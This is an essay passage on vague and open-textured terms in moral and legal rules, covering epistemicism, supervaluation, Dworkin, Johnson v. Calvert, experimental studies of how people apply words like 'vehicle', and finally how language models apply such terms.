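No human could discover this number, so there seems to be a moral truth that nobody can know. Some critics object that moral truths must be able to guide people. Hawthorne replies that they would have to give up an ordinary rule of logic to avoid the conclusion, and that they don't say what would replace it. He adds that people can fear an unknowable truth or take precautions against it. For example, if Darryl worries that forty seconds might be too long, he can look up after ten.

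Williamson also explained why nobody can know where such boundaries are. He thought they depend on how people use a word, in ways too complicated for anyone to work out. If English speakers had used "heap" slightly differently, its boundary would have been somewhere else. Someone who guesses the boundary correctly could therefore easily have been wrong, so they don't know where it is.

Schoenfield objects that this would let linguists settle moral questions. She imagines a couple agonising over whether they may abort a pregnancy at 150 days. An anthropologist gives them data on how their community uses "permissible", and they calculate the answer overnight. Hawthorne thinks the objection misunderstands Williamson, because nobody knows how to calculate a word's boundary from data about its use, however much data they have. This reply answers the objection as Schoenfield states it.

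Robert Williams (2017), in *Indeterminate Oughts*, raises a more serious problem, based on a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. People on two planets use "permissible" to guide action and to decide whom to blame. On one planet they apply the word according to an act's consequences, and on the other according to Kant's categorical imperative. A visitor would think the two peoples disagreed about morality, not that they were discussing different things. If even large differences in use don't change what "permissible" refers to, Williamson can't explain our ignorance by saying that small differences would change it.

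This problem affects "permissible" and "wrong" more than it affects the words in the antecedents of most moral rules. If the visitor met people who called every broken bicycle an injury to its owner, she would probably conclude that they used "injury" more broadly than she did. Epistemicists have a different difficulty with antecedents. They must hold that English usage in 1930 already fixed whether a brain-dead patient on a ventilator was dead, although nobody had yet had to ask. This is even stranger than holding that usage picks out an exact number of grains, since people at least had a scale of grains in mind.

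### Gold, death and hidden natures

Facts about the world may settle where a term applies even when usage does not. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that "gold" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the samples people call gold, even if nobody knows what that nature is. Those samples turned out to consist of atoms with 79 protons, so iron pyrites was never gold, even when everyone mistook it for gold. Waismann's substance with the strange radiation is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, and chemists would discover whether it is gold rather than decide it.

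Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, describes how a real biological kind can act as a "reference magnet" for a word. Several slightly different groups of animals might fit the way people use "orangutan", but if only one of them is a real biological kind, the word refers to that one. That kind may have an exact boundary that biologists will never discover, so this can be another reason to think that a doubtful case has a right answer that we don't know.

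The legal philosopher Michael Moore applied the account of natural kinds to law in 1985. He argued that "death" names a kind of event whose nature people can investigate, so a judge should look for the best theory of what death is rather than what people have usually said. David Brink argued similarly that legislators can be wrong about what their own words cover. A ban on toxic substances, for example, would cover whatever is really toxic, including substances the legislators thought harmless. Brink and other moral realists, who think there are moral facts to discover, extended the account to moral words. On this view, even if everyone in a society called slavery "just", they could have been wrong about what the word applied to.

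The account works well for "toxic", but it needs a single nature to discover. "Jade" turned out to cover two minerals with different chemistry, and "death" may be more like jade than gold. Biologists have not shown whether "death" named the death of the brain or the end of circulation. The same is true of the phone. Damage to a body and the loss of an ability are both real, and nobody expects an experiment to show which of them is injury. Dougherty's *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics* explains that a realist who accepts several equally good kinds can say it is indeterminate which of them a word refers to. On that view, these cases have no right answer after all.

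### Dworkin's right answers

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued, without relying on hidden boundaries or natures, that nearly every hard legal case has a right answer. In one of his examples, a statute makes "sacrilegious" contracts invalid, and Tom and Tim have signed a contract on a Sunday. Competent English speakers disagree about whether that makes it sacrilegious. Dworkin was willing to suppose that the word doesn't settle the question, but he denied that the law therefore fails to settle it. There may be a legal principle that statutes take away people's rights only where their wording clearly does so, which would make the contract valid.

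Dworkin thought a judge should find such principles by looking for the account of the law that fits past decisions and gives them the best moral justification. Two accounts could tie, but he expected this to be very rare in a legal system with so many statutes and decisions to fit. Critics reply that judges will disagree about which justification is best and that none of them can prove their answer. Dworkin answered that a claim can be true even if nobody can prove it to everyone's satisfaction. This is fair, but it shows only that there could be a right answer. It doesn't give skeptics a reason to believe that one justification is almost always morally better than the others.

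Dworkin's separation of words from verdicts is easier to accept. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, argues that a theory of vague words never settles by itself whether the law has a right answer. An epistemicist, who thinks "vehicle" has an exact boundary, could still hold that the law permits a judge to decide either way when nobody can know where that boundary is. Someone who thinks the word has no exact boundary could still hold that legal practice requires judges to treat it as having one.

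Scott Soames argued that a judge applying Hart's ban on vehicles in the park should admit a skateboard if the council wanted to reduce pollution and exclude it if the council wanted to reduce overcrowding. He thought that an epistemicist could not explain this, because if a skateboard is probably a vehicle, it is probably a vehicle whatever the council wanted. Silk replies that the council's purpose may be one of the facts about use that fix what "vehicle" covers in its rule.

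### Three ways to sharpen "mother"

Many philosophers think that people hesitate over cases like the phone because usage has never settled which of several exact meanings a word has. Kit Fine developed supervaluation for such vague words in 1975. A sharpening of a word is a way of making it exact that respects all its settled uses. Under supervaluation, a sentence is true if it holds on every sharpening, false if it fails on every sharpening, and otherwise neither.

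Blackburn gives the example of "mother". Justice Joyce Kennard distinguished genetic, gestational and social motherhood in her dissent in the Supreme Court of California's *Johnson v. Calvert* (1993). Suppose Alice supplied the egg from which Daniel grew, Beth carried him and gave birth, and Carol raised him. All three women are now old, and Daniel accepts the rule "if someone neglects his mother in old age, he acts wrongly".

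| What Daniel does | "Mother" means Alice | "Mother" means Beth | "Mother" means Carol | Does he break the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglects all three women | Breaks it | Breaks it | Breaks it | Yes |
| Cares only for Carol | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it | Unsettled |
| Neglects only Alice | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it | Unsettled |
| Cares for all three, but not for the midwife | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it | No |

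Daniel has a duty not to abandon all three women, even though "mother" is unsettled, because that duty holds on every sharpening of the word. A duty to care for Alice in particular holds on only one. Similarly, one of the three is his mother on every sharpening, but no particular woman is his mother on all of them. A supervaluationist can treat Darryl's case in the same way. Every sharpening of "may" gives a last permissible second, but which second it is varies between sharpenings, so she can accept line 5 of the argument without believing in a hidden boundary.

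A duty that holds on every sharpening can still be useless. Daniel can be sure of keeping the rule by caring for all three women. But suppose that when he was born, all three had refused to feed him, and that the rule was "if a mother lets her newborn starve, she acts wrongly". On every sharpening, one of them would have broken this rule, yet each could say it was not definitely her.

Someone also has to decide which sharpenings to allow. If one of them let "mother" cover all three women, it would no longer be true on every sharpening that Daniel has only one mother. New cases can also make a sharpened term unclear again. In mitochondrial donation, a child gets DNA from two women's eggs, nearly all of it from one, so "genetic mother" now needs sharpening too.

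### Whether the indeterminacy is in words or in the world

Supervaluationists usually locate indeterminacy in language, since the facts of a case are as definite as anything else. Schoenfield argues that moral indeterminacy can't come from language if there are moral facts that are part of the basic structure of the world. Her main reason is that words like "wrong" have a stable reference. If usage fit several meanings equally well, a small change in usage should make one of them fit best, and the word would then refer to something slightly different. Since "wrong" doesn't shift in this way, she concludes that any vagueness about what is wrong must belong to the world itself.

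Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, replies that "wrong" gets its reference from its role in people's reasoning, not from the list of acts they apply it to. People who judge an act wrong go on to blame whoever did it. According to Sud, the word refers to whatever property makes this step from judgment to blame most rational.

He then considers cutting off an innocent bystander's arm to save five people. Suppose this act has one exact property, wrong₁, but lacks a very similar one, wrong₂. It seems no more rational to blame people for acts that are wrong₁ than for acts that are wrong₂, so it is indeterminate which of the two properties "wrong" refers to. This would still be so if people became more tolerant of amputations but continued to blame those they thought had acted wrongly. "Wrong" would then be both stable and indeterminate, which Schoenfield thought impossible.

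Schoenfield had anticipated a theory like this. She argued that moral vagueness would remain even in a language that described only the most basic features of reality, and so would have to be in the world. Sud answers by inventing two words, "elecuark" and "quarton". One refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark, but nobody has specified which is which. Sentences with these words can be indeterminate even though they concern basic physics, and the indeterminacy comes from the words rather than the particles.

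Sud's reply shows that the realist has a choice, but the option it defends requires her to believe in a great many moral properties that barely differ. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, also defends a semantic account, but one in which the reference of vague moral terms shifts, partly with usage. Understanding the phone case does not require settling this dispute, because "injure" does not seem to have the special stability of "wrong".

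Expressivists can't easily say that usage has left several properties tied as the meaning of "wrong", because they think that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval rather than describing a property. *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness* (Gamester, 2025) shows that other accounts of vagueness don't suit them either. For example, many expressivists hold that to call a sentence true is just to assert it. On that view, if "looking away for forty seconds is wrong" is not true, then looking away for forty seconds is not wrong, which makes the sentence false. So these expressivists can't say that the sentence is neither true nor false.

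Gamester proposes that indeterminate moral questions are those that no inquiry could resolve. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a question indeterminate. For example, he doesn't know how much cash is in his wallet, but he doesn't regard the amount as vague, because he could count it. His proposal fits the phone case well, since both sides can know everything that happened and still disagree.

### What each view implies about finite rules

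An epistemicist has to hold that the existing meaning of a rule settles every case. She can also accept that some finite set of rules states exactly what counts as an injury. But nobody could know which set that was, so people who wanted a usable rule would still have to stipulate one.

The account of natural kinds gives the best reason to think that a finite rule can settle whether a new case matches the samples. "Anything with the same nature as these samples is gold" is one sentence, but it covers substances that nobody has imagined, and applying it takes chemistry rather than further rules. This reply depends on the samples sharing one nature, so it helps with gold and toxins but not much with injury.

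Dworkin thinks a judge still has work to do when a rule's wording doesn't settle a case. He can agree that no finite list of rules settles every case, because he doesn't think the right answer comes from a list. Only those who think there is no right answer can say that finite rules leave a case fully unsettled. Even they can accept that a legislature could settle every case anyone has thought of by choosing a more precise meaning for "mother". If Schoenfield is right about the word "wrong", whether some acts are wrong would remain indeterminate even for people who spoke a perfect language.

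### Acting when it is indeterminate what one ought to do

Williams describes someone who, at a party, made a borderline promise to vote for Mary. She remembers exactly what she said, but her words were ambiguous and she was fairly drunk. She has since learned that Fred's policies are much better. If nothing but a promise would oblige her to vote for Mary, it is indeterminate whether she ought to, and she still has to vote.

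One option is to treat the indeterminacy as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose an act is worth 1 if a disputed word applies and 0 if it doesn't, and a person is half confident that it applies. The act's expected value is 0.5, so she should prefer an alternative that is certainly worth 0.8. But it is odd to be half confident of something while knowing there is no fact about it. To use this method, she must also decide whether her uncertainty is about facts or about morality. Williams thinks that uncertainty about morality itself should not affect the calculation, but he can't find a decisive argument for classifying this uncertainty either way.

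Another option is to change one's view of truth. Williams imagines a bower bird that values a situation by the number of blue things in it. The bird can create one blue thing or two borderline blue things. If borderline claims are neither true nor false, and the bird counts only things that it is true to call blue, the two borderline things add nothing and the bird should create the blue one. If borderline claims are both true and false, the two borderline things add 2 and the bird should create them. If truth comes in degrees, two things that are blue to degree 0.6 add 1.2, which is more than the 1 added by the blue thing, but two that are blue to degree 0.4 add only 0.8.

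"Don't break promises" and "don't do what it is true to call breaking a promise" seem to forbid the same acts, but on some of these theories they therefore differ in borderline cases. Williams thinks degrees of truth give the best advice. Suppose someone has promised the bird something blue and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. She should obviously bring the spoon, and she will if she chooses the act that is permissible to the highest degree. The other two theories have trouble explaining why she couldn't just as well bring the fork.

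On Williams's own proposal, which he calls "mind making", a choice is permissible, as far as guidance goes, if it is not determinately wrong. The woman may vote for either candidate, but she can't simply toss a coin. If she votes for Mary, she has to judge that what she said was a promise and treat similar remarks as promises from then on. Otherwise she might decide one way today and the other next week, and end up definitely worse off than if she had been consistent.

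A critic who takes no side on whether she promised has no basis for blaming her. But she could easily have decided the other way, so her method was not a reliable way to do what was right. Williams thinks this explains why such decisions are uncomfortable. It also explains why a good person brings the spoon, since she avoids relying on an arbitrary judgment when another option is clearly permissible.

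Someone who is unsure whether wiping another man's phone would injure him can follow the same advice by leaving the phone alone. Daniel's situation is harder if he can afford a carer for only one of the three women, because none of his options keeps the rule on every sharpening. He may choose Carol, but he must then be willing to say that a friend in the same position should also look after the woman who raised her.

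### Doubtful laws and drinking chocolate

Catholic theologians argued about similar choices for centuries. Church fasts restricted food but generally allowed drink, and in the seventeenth century theologians had to decide whether chocolate, a nourishing drink from the Americas, broke a fast. Cardinal Francesco Maria Brancaccio argued in 1664 that it did not. Other theologians thought that something so filling counted as food.

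In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina proposed that a person in doubt may act on a probable opinion even if the opposite opinion is more probable. This rule became known as probabilism. "Probable" meant that respectable arguments or authorities supported an opinion, not that it was more likely than not to be true. Probabilists reasoned that a law does not bind anyone when it is doubtful whether it applies, so a person with good authority for calling chocolate a drink could have some during a fast.

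Probabiliorists thought she could drink the chocolate only if the arguments for doing so were stronger than the arguments against. Tutiorists told her to take the safer course and abstain, unless it was practically certain that chocolate was allowed. In the eighteenth century Alphonsus Liguori defended a compromise that let her drink it if the opinions on each side were about equally probable.

Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57), in which a Jesuit explains that a single eminent scholar can make an opinion probable. Since scholars disagreed about almost everything, a person could nearly always find one who permitted what he wanted to do. Pascal was unfair to the more careful probabilists, but people did abuse the doctrine. Pope Innocent XI condemned a list of lax opinions in 1679, and Alexander VIII condemned the strictest form of tutiorism in 1690.

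Williams's test resembles probabilism, since both permit what is not clearly forbidden. But the theologians mostly thought they were in doubt about what a law required, while Williams is concerned with cases where there may be no right answer to find. His requirement of consistency also answers part of Pascal's complaint. Someone who calls chocolate a drink during a fast can't call it food when he wants credit for feeding the hungry. However, the requirement doesn't prevent him from choosing the convenient answer the first time.

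Tutiorism is good advice about chocolate, because going without it is a small sacrifice and breaks no other rule. It doesn't help when every option may violate a duty, as in Daniel's case. Judges are often in his position, because a court that rejects one woman's claim to be a child's mother may be taking the child from its mother.

### How a court chose a mother

Crispina Calvert could produce eggs but could not carry a pregnancy. In January 1990 she and her husband Mark agreed to pay Anna Johnson $10,000 to bear a child from Crispina's egg and Mark's sperm. Relations broke down during the pregnancy. Anna threatened to keep the child unless the Calverts paid the balance, and both sides went to court. The baby was born in September.

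California legislators passed the Uniform Parentage Act in 1975 to give children of unmarried parents equal rights. The Act let a woman show that she was a child's natural mother by proving that she had given birth, and the Supreme Court of California held that she could also use a blood test showing that she was genetically related to the child. Anna could prove that she had given birth, and Crispina could prove that she was genetically related. The court found no preference in the Act for either kind of proof, but it also held that a child could have only one natural mother.

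The majority decided that when one woman gives birth to a child and another is its genetic mother, the natural mother is the one who intended to bring about the birth of a child to raise as her own. Crispina was therefore the natural mother. The judges reasoned that the child would not have existed if the Calverts had not acted on their intention. They also thought the rule would give children more certainty, especially if neither woman wanted the baby. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the vote was 6–1.

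The majority presented this as ordinary interpretation of an old statute in a new setting. They compared it to a case where a court applied the burglary law to a man who entered a home to sell fraudulent securities. But the words of the burglary law plainly covered that man, while the Act's tests pointed to both women. Kennard objected that nothing in the Act made intention the tiebreaker. She would have decided by asking which arrangement was best for the child.

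Crispina was the child's mother on the genetic and social sharpenings, and Anna only on the gestational one. Some philosophers measure a sentence's degree of truth by the share of sharpenings on which it holds, which would make it two-thirds true that Crispina was the mother if the three sharpenings counted equally. But Kennard thought the majority had undervalued the commitment involved in pregnancy. A follower of Dworkin would say that the judges were looking for the best justification of family law and that one side found it. A supervaluationist would say that they gave "natural mother" a more exact meaning. On either account, they had to give reasons that went beyond the meaning of the term.

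The 1993 judges also settled less than they seemed to. They had needed the intention test as a tie-breaker because they allowed a child only one natural mother. In 2005 the same court considered a woman who had given her eggs to her female partner so that they could raise the resulting twins together. It held that both women were the children's parents. Because it no longer had to choose between them, it declined to use the intention test.

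## Experiments on how people apply the terms of rules

The California judges had to choose between two women who each had a good claim to be the child's mother. Most words are easier to apply than "mother" was in that case. Hart and Fuller disagreed about whether people need to know a rule's purpose to recognise the easy cases. Both were partly guessing about how people apply rules, and psychologists and legal scholars have since asked thousands of people about cases like theirs.

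### Cars, canoes and crutches

In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) asked 96 American judges, 232 students from leading law schools and 201 people recruited online about 25 objects that might be vehicles. He randomly assigned some of each group to answer yes or no to questions such as "Is a canoe a vehicle?", without mentioning a rule or purpose.

All the judges who answered these questions said that buses, trucks and ambulances are vehicles, and only 8 per cent said that a pair of crutches is one. Each of the three groups split about evenly on the canoe. Roughly one person in twenty denied that a car is a vehicle. Some of these people also denied that a vehicle is a vehicle, so they had probably clicked carelessly.

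These results are good evidence for Hart's distinction between core and penumbra. People who were given no purpose for the rule still agreed about buses, which is hard to explain if Fuller was right that we must know what a rule is for to recognise a plain case. Legal experience made little difference, and the judges agreed about canoes no more than the other participants did.

The split on canoes is harder to interpret, because yes-or-no answers don't show how confident people were. Perhaps half were sure that a canoe is a vehicle and half were sure that it isn't, or perhaps nearly everyone hesitated and then guessed.

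### Definitions and usage data

Judges often look up a disputed word in a dictionary, and some now search large databases of text to see how people use it. Tobia tested both methods on the participants who had not answered the plain questions. Some read a dictionary entry defining "vehicle" as a means of carrying or transporting something. Others saw sample sentences and a list of words that often appear near "vehicle", such as "electric" and "motor". In both cases he replaced "vehicle" with an invented word, "ailac", so that participants had to rely on the information he gave them rather than what they already knew.

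The definition led judges to apply "vehicle" too broadly, and most of those who used it counted a shoulder carrier for babies as a vehicle. Judges who relied on the usage data were too strict, so about four in five of them excluded aeroplanes and about a third excluded buses. If we treat the majority's ordinary answer as correct, each method led judges to the wrong answer about 30 per cent of the time. Tobia then repeated the experiment with 2,835 people and ten words, including "weapon", "food" and "labor", and the error rates were somewhat higher.

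A definition that is accurate enough for someone who already knows the word can therefore still mislead someone who has only the definition. We would expect this from the argument about chains of definitions, because "carrying" is no easier to apply to a baby carrier than "vehicle" is.

Tobia, Egbert and Lee (2023), in *Triangulating Ordinary Meaning*, suggest that courts could combine dictionaries, usage data and surveys. This should help when one method has an obvious flaw that the others lack. It won't help much in deciding whether a canoe is a vehicle, because nearly all the judges given the dictionary definition said it was, nearly all those given the usage data said it wasn't, and those given neither were divided.

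### Robins, penguins and prototypes

Prototype theory is one explanation of why some cases are easier to classify than others. It holds that people organise many categories around a best example, the prototype, and classify other things by how closely they resemble it. In the 1970s the American psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one, and that they think of typical members first when asked for examples. Her findings conflicted with the older view that a category has a set of features that all its members have and nothing else has, so every member belongs to it equally.

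In *Rethinking Hart*, Zeifert (2020) argues that Hart anticipated this theory. Hart described debatable cases as ones that only partly resemble the standard instance, much as Rosch described the less typical members of a category. The theory also explains how a person can recognise a vehicle without being able to define one.

However, an atypical case need not be a doubtful one, as a penguin is an unusual bird but definitely a bird. In another of Tobia's experiments, 82 people rated whether each of ten objects was "prototypically" a vehicle and whether it was "technically" a vehicle. He compared these ratings with other people's yes-or-no answers. The answers correlated almost perfectly with the technical ratings (0.99, where 1 is a perfect match) and less closely with the prototype ratings (0.72). Ten objects are not many, but the result suggests that the core of "vehicle" includes more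 than typical vehicles.

The distinction also applies to McBoyle's stolen aeroplane. Holmes was describing the prototype when he said that "vehicle" calls to mind something that moves on land. Most people in Tobia's survey said that an aeroplane is a vehicle. Usage may have changed since 1931, but Holmes could also have argued that fair warning requires courts to read criminal statutes as covering only typical cases. Tobia notes that a rule's wording can favour either reading. "Any and all vehicles" suggests everything that is technically a vehicle, whereas "cars, trucks and other vehicles" suggests the typical ones.

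Prototype theory doesn't determine which resemblances should count. In the wiped phone example, a psychologist could measure which resemblance to a broken arm people notice first, but that wouldn't settle whether it is the one that matters for the rule about injury.

### Clean shoes and muddy feet

Tobia asked about words on their own, not in rules. Other researchers have asked whether someone broke a rule, which is closer to what Hart and Fuller disagreed about. One team surveyed volunteers, mostly Brazilian and recruited largely through social media. In one example, John bans shoes from his flat to keep the floors clean. A friend who comes in wearing brand-new shoes violates the rule's wording but not its purpose, while a friend who comes in with muddy bare feet follows the wording but defeats the purpose.

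The team gave 200 people similar cases about shoes in a flat, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in a classroom. They estimated that people would see a violation 62 per cent of the time when someone had broken only the wording of a rule, and 22 per cent of the time when someone had defeated only its purpose. Participants with legal training showed the same pattern. Wording mattered more, as Hart would have expected, but more than a third of the answers about wording-only cases found no violation.

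Those people almost certainly did not doubt that the new shoes were shoes. The team also asked questions such as whether the visitor had worn shoes in the house, and the answers closely followed the wording of the rules. In an earlier survey of 272 people about a restaurant that bans dogs to protect customers from nuisance, 97 per cent said that a badly behaved dog broke the rule, 48 per cent said that a guide dog did, and 7 per cent said that a goldfish did. The 52 per cent who did not say that the guide dog broke the rule presumably knew that it was a dog and wanted an exception for it. These results support Schauer's view that we can tell what a rule's words cover before we decide whether to follow them.

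A further experiment with 364 people suggests that the form of the question matters too. Half of them judged both whether the person in each case had broken the rule and whether he was morally blameworthy. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 7 meant strong agreement that he had broken the rule, their average was 4.58 when he had violated only its wording and 3.45 when he had defeated only its purpose. The other half, who judged only whether he had broken the rule, gave nearly the same average in both cases (3.46 and 3.54).

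One explanation is that people who have no other way to express disapproval do so by saying that someone broke the rule. Another is that the ordinary idea of breaking a rule is partly moral, so people who leave blame out of it have narrowed the idea. The researchers accept that their results fit both explanations. The first would support Hart and the second would support Fuller.

All of these cases were fairly clear. The team also wrote 24 borderline ones, such as a driver who dictates a message to his phone where sending text messages while driving is a crime. Different people judged whether he had sent a text message while driving, whether he deserved blame, and whether he had broken the law. Across the 24 cases, verdicts on whether the rule was broken correlated at 0.55 with verdicts on its wording and at 0.61 with verdicts on blame. Purpose and morality therefore seem to matter about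 as much as wording in doubtful cases. Hart could accept this, since these cases are in the penumbra.

A different team reached a similar conclusion about the park rule by showing people two objects at a time. The team asked some people which object was the better example of a vehicle, others which was the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and others which was the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the meaning of "vehicle" and the intention behind the sign influenced which object people chose as the worse violation.

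### Rules with bad purposes

In most of these cases the rule had a decent purpose, so people who seemed to care about what the rule-maker wanted may have cared about what was right. *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, by Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023), reports six experiments with 2,473 people in total. In the first, the researchers tried to separate these two concerns by giving 127 students on an Irish law course rules that had either a good purpose or a bad one. For example, a family adopts the rule "Do not touch anyone outside the home", either to avoid a dangerous virus or to keep itself racially pure. The students rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that someone had violated the rule.

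| What the person did | Average if the rule had a good purpose | Average if the rule had a bad purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Went against neither wording nor purpose | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Went against the wording only | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| Defeated the purpose only | 3.96 | 2.30 |
| Went against both | 6.25 | 4.78 |

Defeating a good purpose raised the ratings by about two points overall. Defeating a bad one raised them so little that the difference could easily be due to chance. The students gave weight to a purpose mainly when they approved of it, so they apparently weren't trying to carry out the rule-maker's wishes, whatever they were. This supports Fuller's general belief that people mix law with morality. But it counts against the view that reading a rule by its purpose is a neutral way to find out what its author meant, since a neutral reader would also give weight to bad purposes, like that of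 the Nazi judge in Hart's example.

In the second experiment, Flanagan and colleagues kept the wording and purpose of each rule the same and changed only how badly the person had behaved in other ways. In the restaurant example, the dog's owner either looks after it well or carries it in an uncomfortable carrier just after an operation. This difference doesn't affect whether the animal is a dog or how much it bothers other diners. The 168 students gave an average rating of 2.60 to people who had gone against only the wording and were otherwise blameless, and 4.37 to those who had behaved badly.

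A third experiment, with 213 people online, let participants report their moral disapproval separately. The gap was then only 0.68 points (4.74 against 4.06). The comparison is rough because the participants and questions differed between experiments, but it suggests that much of the effect, though not all, came from people using the question about the rule to condemn the person.

Flanagan and colleagues also made some people answer quickly, within four seconds in one experiment, and made others wait first. The hurried people departed further from the wording of the rules than those who had time to reflect. This is a problem for the view that a quick impression of a case is the best guide to whether a rule's terms apply. It is less of a problem for McDowell, who was describing what a kind person notices about how to act. Someone who immediately sees that the blind man should be allowed to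 eat with his guide dog may be right about that, even if she is wrong to say that he followed the rule.

Rules also influence moral judgments. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports that people judged an act more wrong, and the person who did it less moral, when they learned the act was illegal. A correlation between blame and verdicts about rules therefore doesn't show which causes the other. The experiment with the dog owner is better evidence that blame affects these verdicts, because the researchers varied how badly he behaved and kept the rule the same.

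### Why groups drift towards the wording

If moral judgment affects how people apply rules, groups with different moral views should find it hard to agree. *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) describes studies with 5,794 people, including a survey experiment in 15 countries. People generally relied more on a rule's wording than on its purpose, but the size of this difference varied a great deal between countries because moral judgments affected verdicts more in some places than in others. Legal experts set their moral judgments aside more than laypeople did and so kept closer to the wording.

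In another of the studies, a two-player game, players read rules more literally when they had an incentive to give the same verdict but could not communicate. This is probably because a player doesn't know whether her partner approves of the rule or how much he cares about its purpose, but does know that he has read the same words, which makes the wording an obvious basis for matching his verdict.

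These results fit well with Tobia's finding that judges and laypeople had almost the same idea of what a vehicle is. Legal experts and laypeople did differ about who had broken a rule, so legal training seems to change how people apply the words of a rule more than how they understand them. There may be exceptions, since *Ordinary Meaning and Ordinary People* presents evidence that people expect some words in statutes to have technical legal meanings.

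The game also suggests that there is less reason to read moral rules literally than legal ones. A citizen has to predict what a judge she has never met will decide, but a woman who wonders whether she injured her brother can talk to her brother and doesn't need a stranger to reach the same verdict. Families and clubs, however, also have rules that people must follow without discussing each case, and there the literal wording may be useful for the same reason as in law.

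### Disagreement about codes of ethics

Most terms in professional codes are harder to apply than "vehicle". In *Scenarios and Recommendations for Ethical Interpretive AI*, Licato, Marji and Abraham (2019) took 76 rules from such codes, each with a phrase like "protecting the public interest" or "providing fair compensation". They collected 636 short scenarios for these phrases, written by people with American graduate degrees. Other people with graduate degrees then gave 2,425 ratings, with reasons, of how well the phrase fitted each scenario, from 1 for a very clear non-example to 5 for a very clear example.

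To measure agreement, they used a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how much people disagree about the same scenarios with how much they would disagree if somebody shuffled all their ratings at random:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement we would expect if the ratings were shuffled. Alpha is 1 when people agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than shuffled ratings would, and negative when they agree less than that.

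Suppose two people say whether each of five acts is an injury. They both say yes to two acts, both say no to two others and disagree about the fifth, so Dₒ is 1/5. Their ten answers are five yeses and five noes. Whichever answer we pick, five of the other nine differ from it, so Dₑ is 5/9. Alpha is therefore 1 − (1/5)/(5/9), or 0.64. This is lower than 0.8, the proportion of acts they agreed about, because they would have agreed about some of the acts by chance.

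Licato and colleagues analysed ratings from 1 to 5 with a version of alpha that treats a large gap between two ratings as worse than a small one. They got 0.296, which means the disagreement was about 70 per cent of what shuffling the ratings would produce.

The figure doesn't measure everyday disagreement, so it counts less against Hart than it seems to. The researchers picked phrases that immediately suggested competing interpretations to them. They also asked for clear examples, clear non-examples and borderline cases, so a third of the scenarios they requested were meant to be doubtful. On the other hand, they removed or corrected some outlying ratings, which probably made agreement look slightly better than it was. A separate figure for the scenarios that people meant to be clear would better test whether these phrases have a core.

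The reasons people gave show that some of the disagreement had little to do with what the terms meant. In one scenario, a chemist earns more than colleagues in similar roles. Two people thought this was plainly not fair compensation, because similar workers should get similar pay, and one thought it was more than fair. The scenario doesn't include the reason she earns more, which might have settled the disagreement.

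In another case, a vet beats a noisy dog. Three people rated this as a very clear example of "having deficient character". The fourth gave it the lowest rating, despite agreeing that the beating showed a deficiency of character. The rule told vets to report deficient colleagues, and this person objected that the beating had nothing to do with reporting anyone. So all four agreed that the phrase applied, but the fourth based the rating on the rest of the rule.

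The case of a massage therapist who brushes her teeth every morning is a better example of a dispute about a term. Three people thought she was "projecting a professional image", at least in a small way. The fourth thought she wasn't, because she ought to brush her teeth anyway. All four knew what she had done, but they differed over whether something everyone is expected to do can count as projecting an image.

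People often disagreed even when they were confident. Most scenarios had none of the special features the researchers labelled, such as a stated reason for the act, and 53 per cent of the ratings for these scenarios were at either extreme of the scale. A person's certainty that a phrase fits is therefore weak evidence that other educated people will agree.

### Agreement and correctness

None of these studies is a good test of whether trained judgment improves matching. Judges have no special training in canoes, so it isn't surprising that they were as divided as everyone else. A better test would compare people with and without relevant practice, for example by asking nurses and accountants which patients are in distress. Even if the nurses agreed with each other more, people who train together can learn the same mistake, so we would need separate evidence that they were right, such as what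 the patients said later.

Researchers also can't determine from a survey how much agreement is enough. Tobia calculated his error rates using several standards, counting an object as a vehicle if at least 50, 75 or 90 per cent of people said it was. Using the same answers, the error rate for judges who relied on the dictionary was 30 per cent under the lowest standard and 51 per cent under the highest. He didn't choose between the standards.

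Agreement supports a verdict more strongly for some words than for others. When everyone says that a bus is a vehicle, it almost certainly is one, because nobody expects scientists to discover that buses were never vehicles. But people can agree that something is gold and be wrong, as the mistake about iron pyrites shows. They can also agree wrongly about "fair compensation", since most people in a profession may think a low wage is fair because they have never seen a better one.

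Another reason for caution is that players in the two-player game read rules more literally to match each other, not because they had learned anything new about the cases. If a reward for matching led 90 per cent of people to call a canoe a vehicle, the half of Tobia's judges who said it was not one would not thereby be shown wrong. But if people kept talking that way after the rewards stopped, "vehicle" would eventually come to cover canoes.

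## Language models applying open-textured rules

Tobia's judges could tell that a bus is a vehicle without consulting a definition, because they had heard and read the word all their lives. Lanzarone and Gobbo's program had no such background, so a programmer had to write down which classes of thing counted. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, are closer to the judges in this respect, because developers train them to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing that includes many uses of words like "vehicle" and "injure". Some judges and scholars hope that this training gives the models the experience with words that written rules don't provide.

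### Applying "injure" without a definition

If a logic program has no rule that connects phones with injuries, it derives nothing about the wiped phone, and the programmer can see what is missing. A language model contains no stated definition of "injure". When asked whether wiping the phone injured its owner, it produces an answer by calculating how probable each possible next word is, using numbers adjusted in training. It can do this for almost any case, including one that nobody has discussed before, so nobody has to anticipate the case. But gaps are hidden, because the model may answer an open question as fluently as an easy one.

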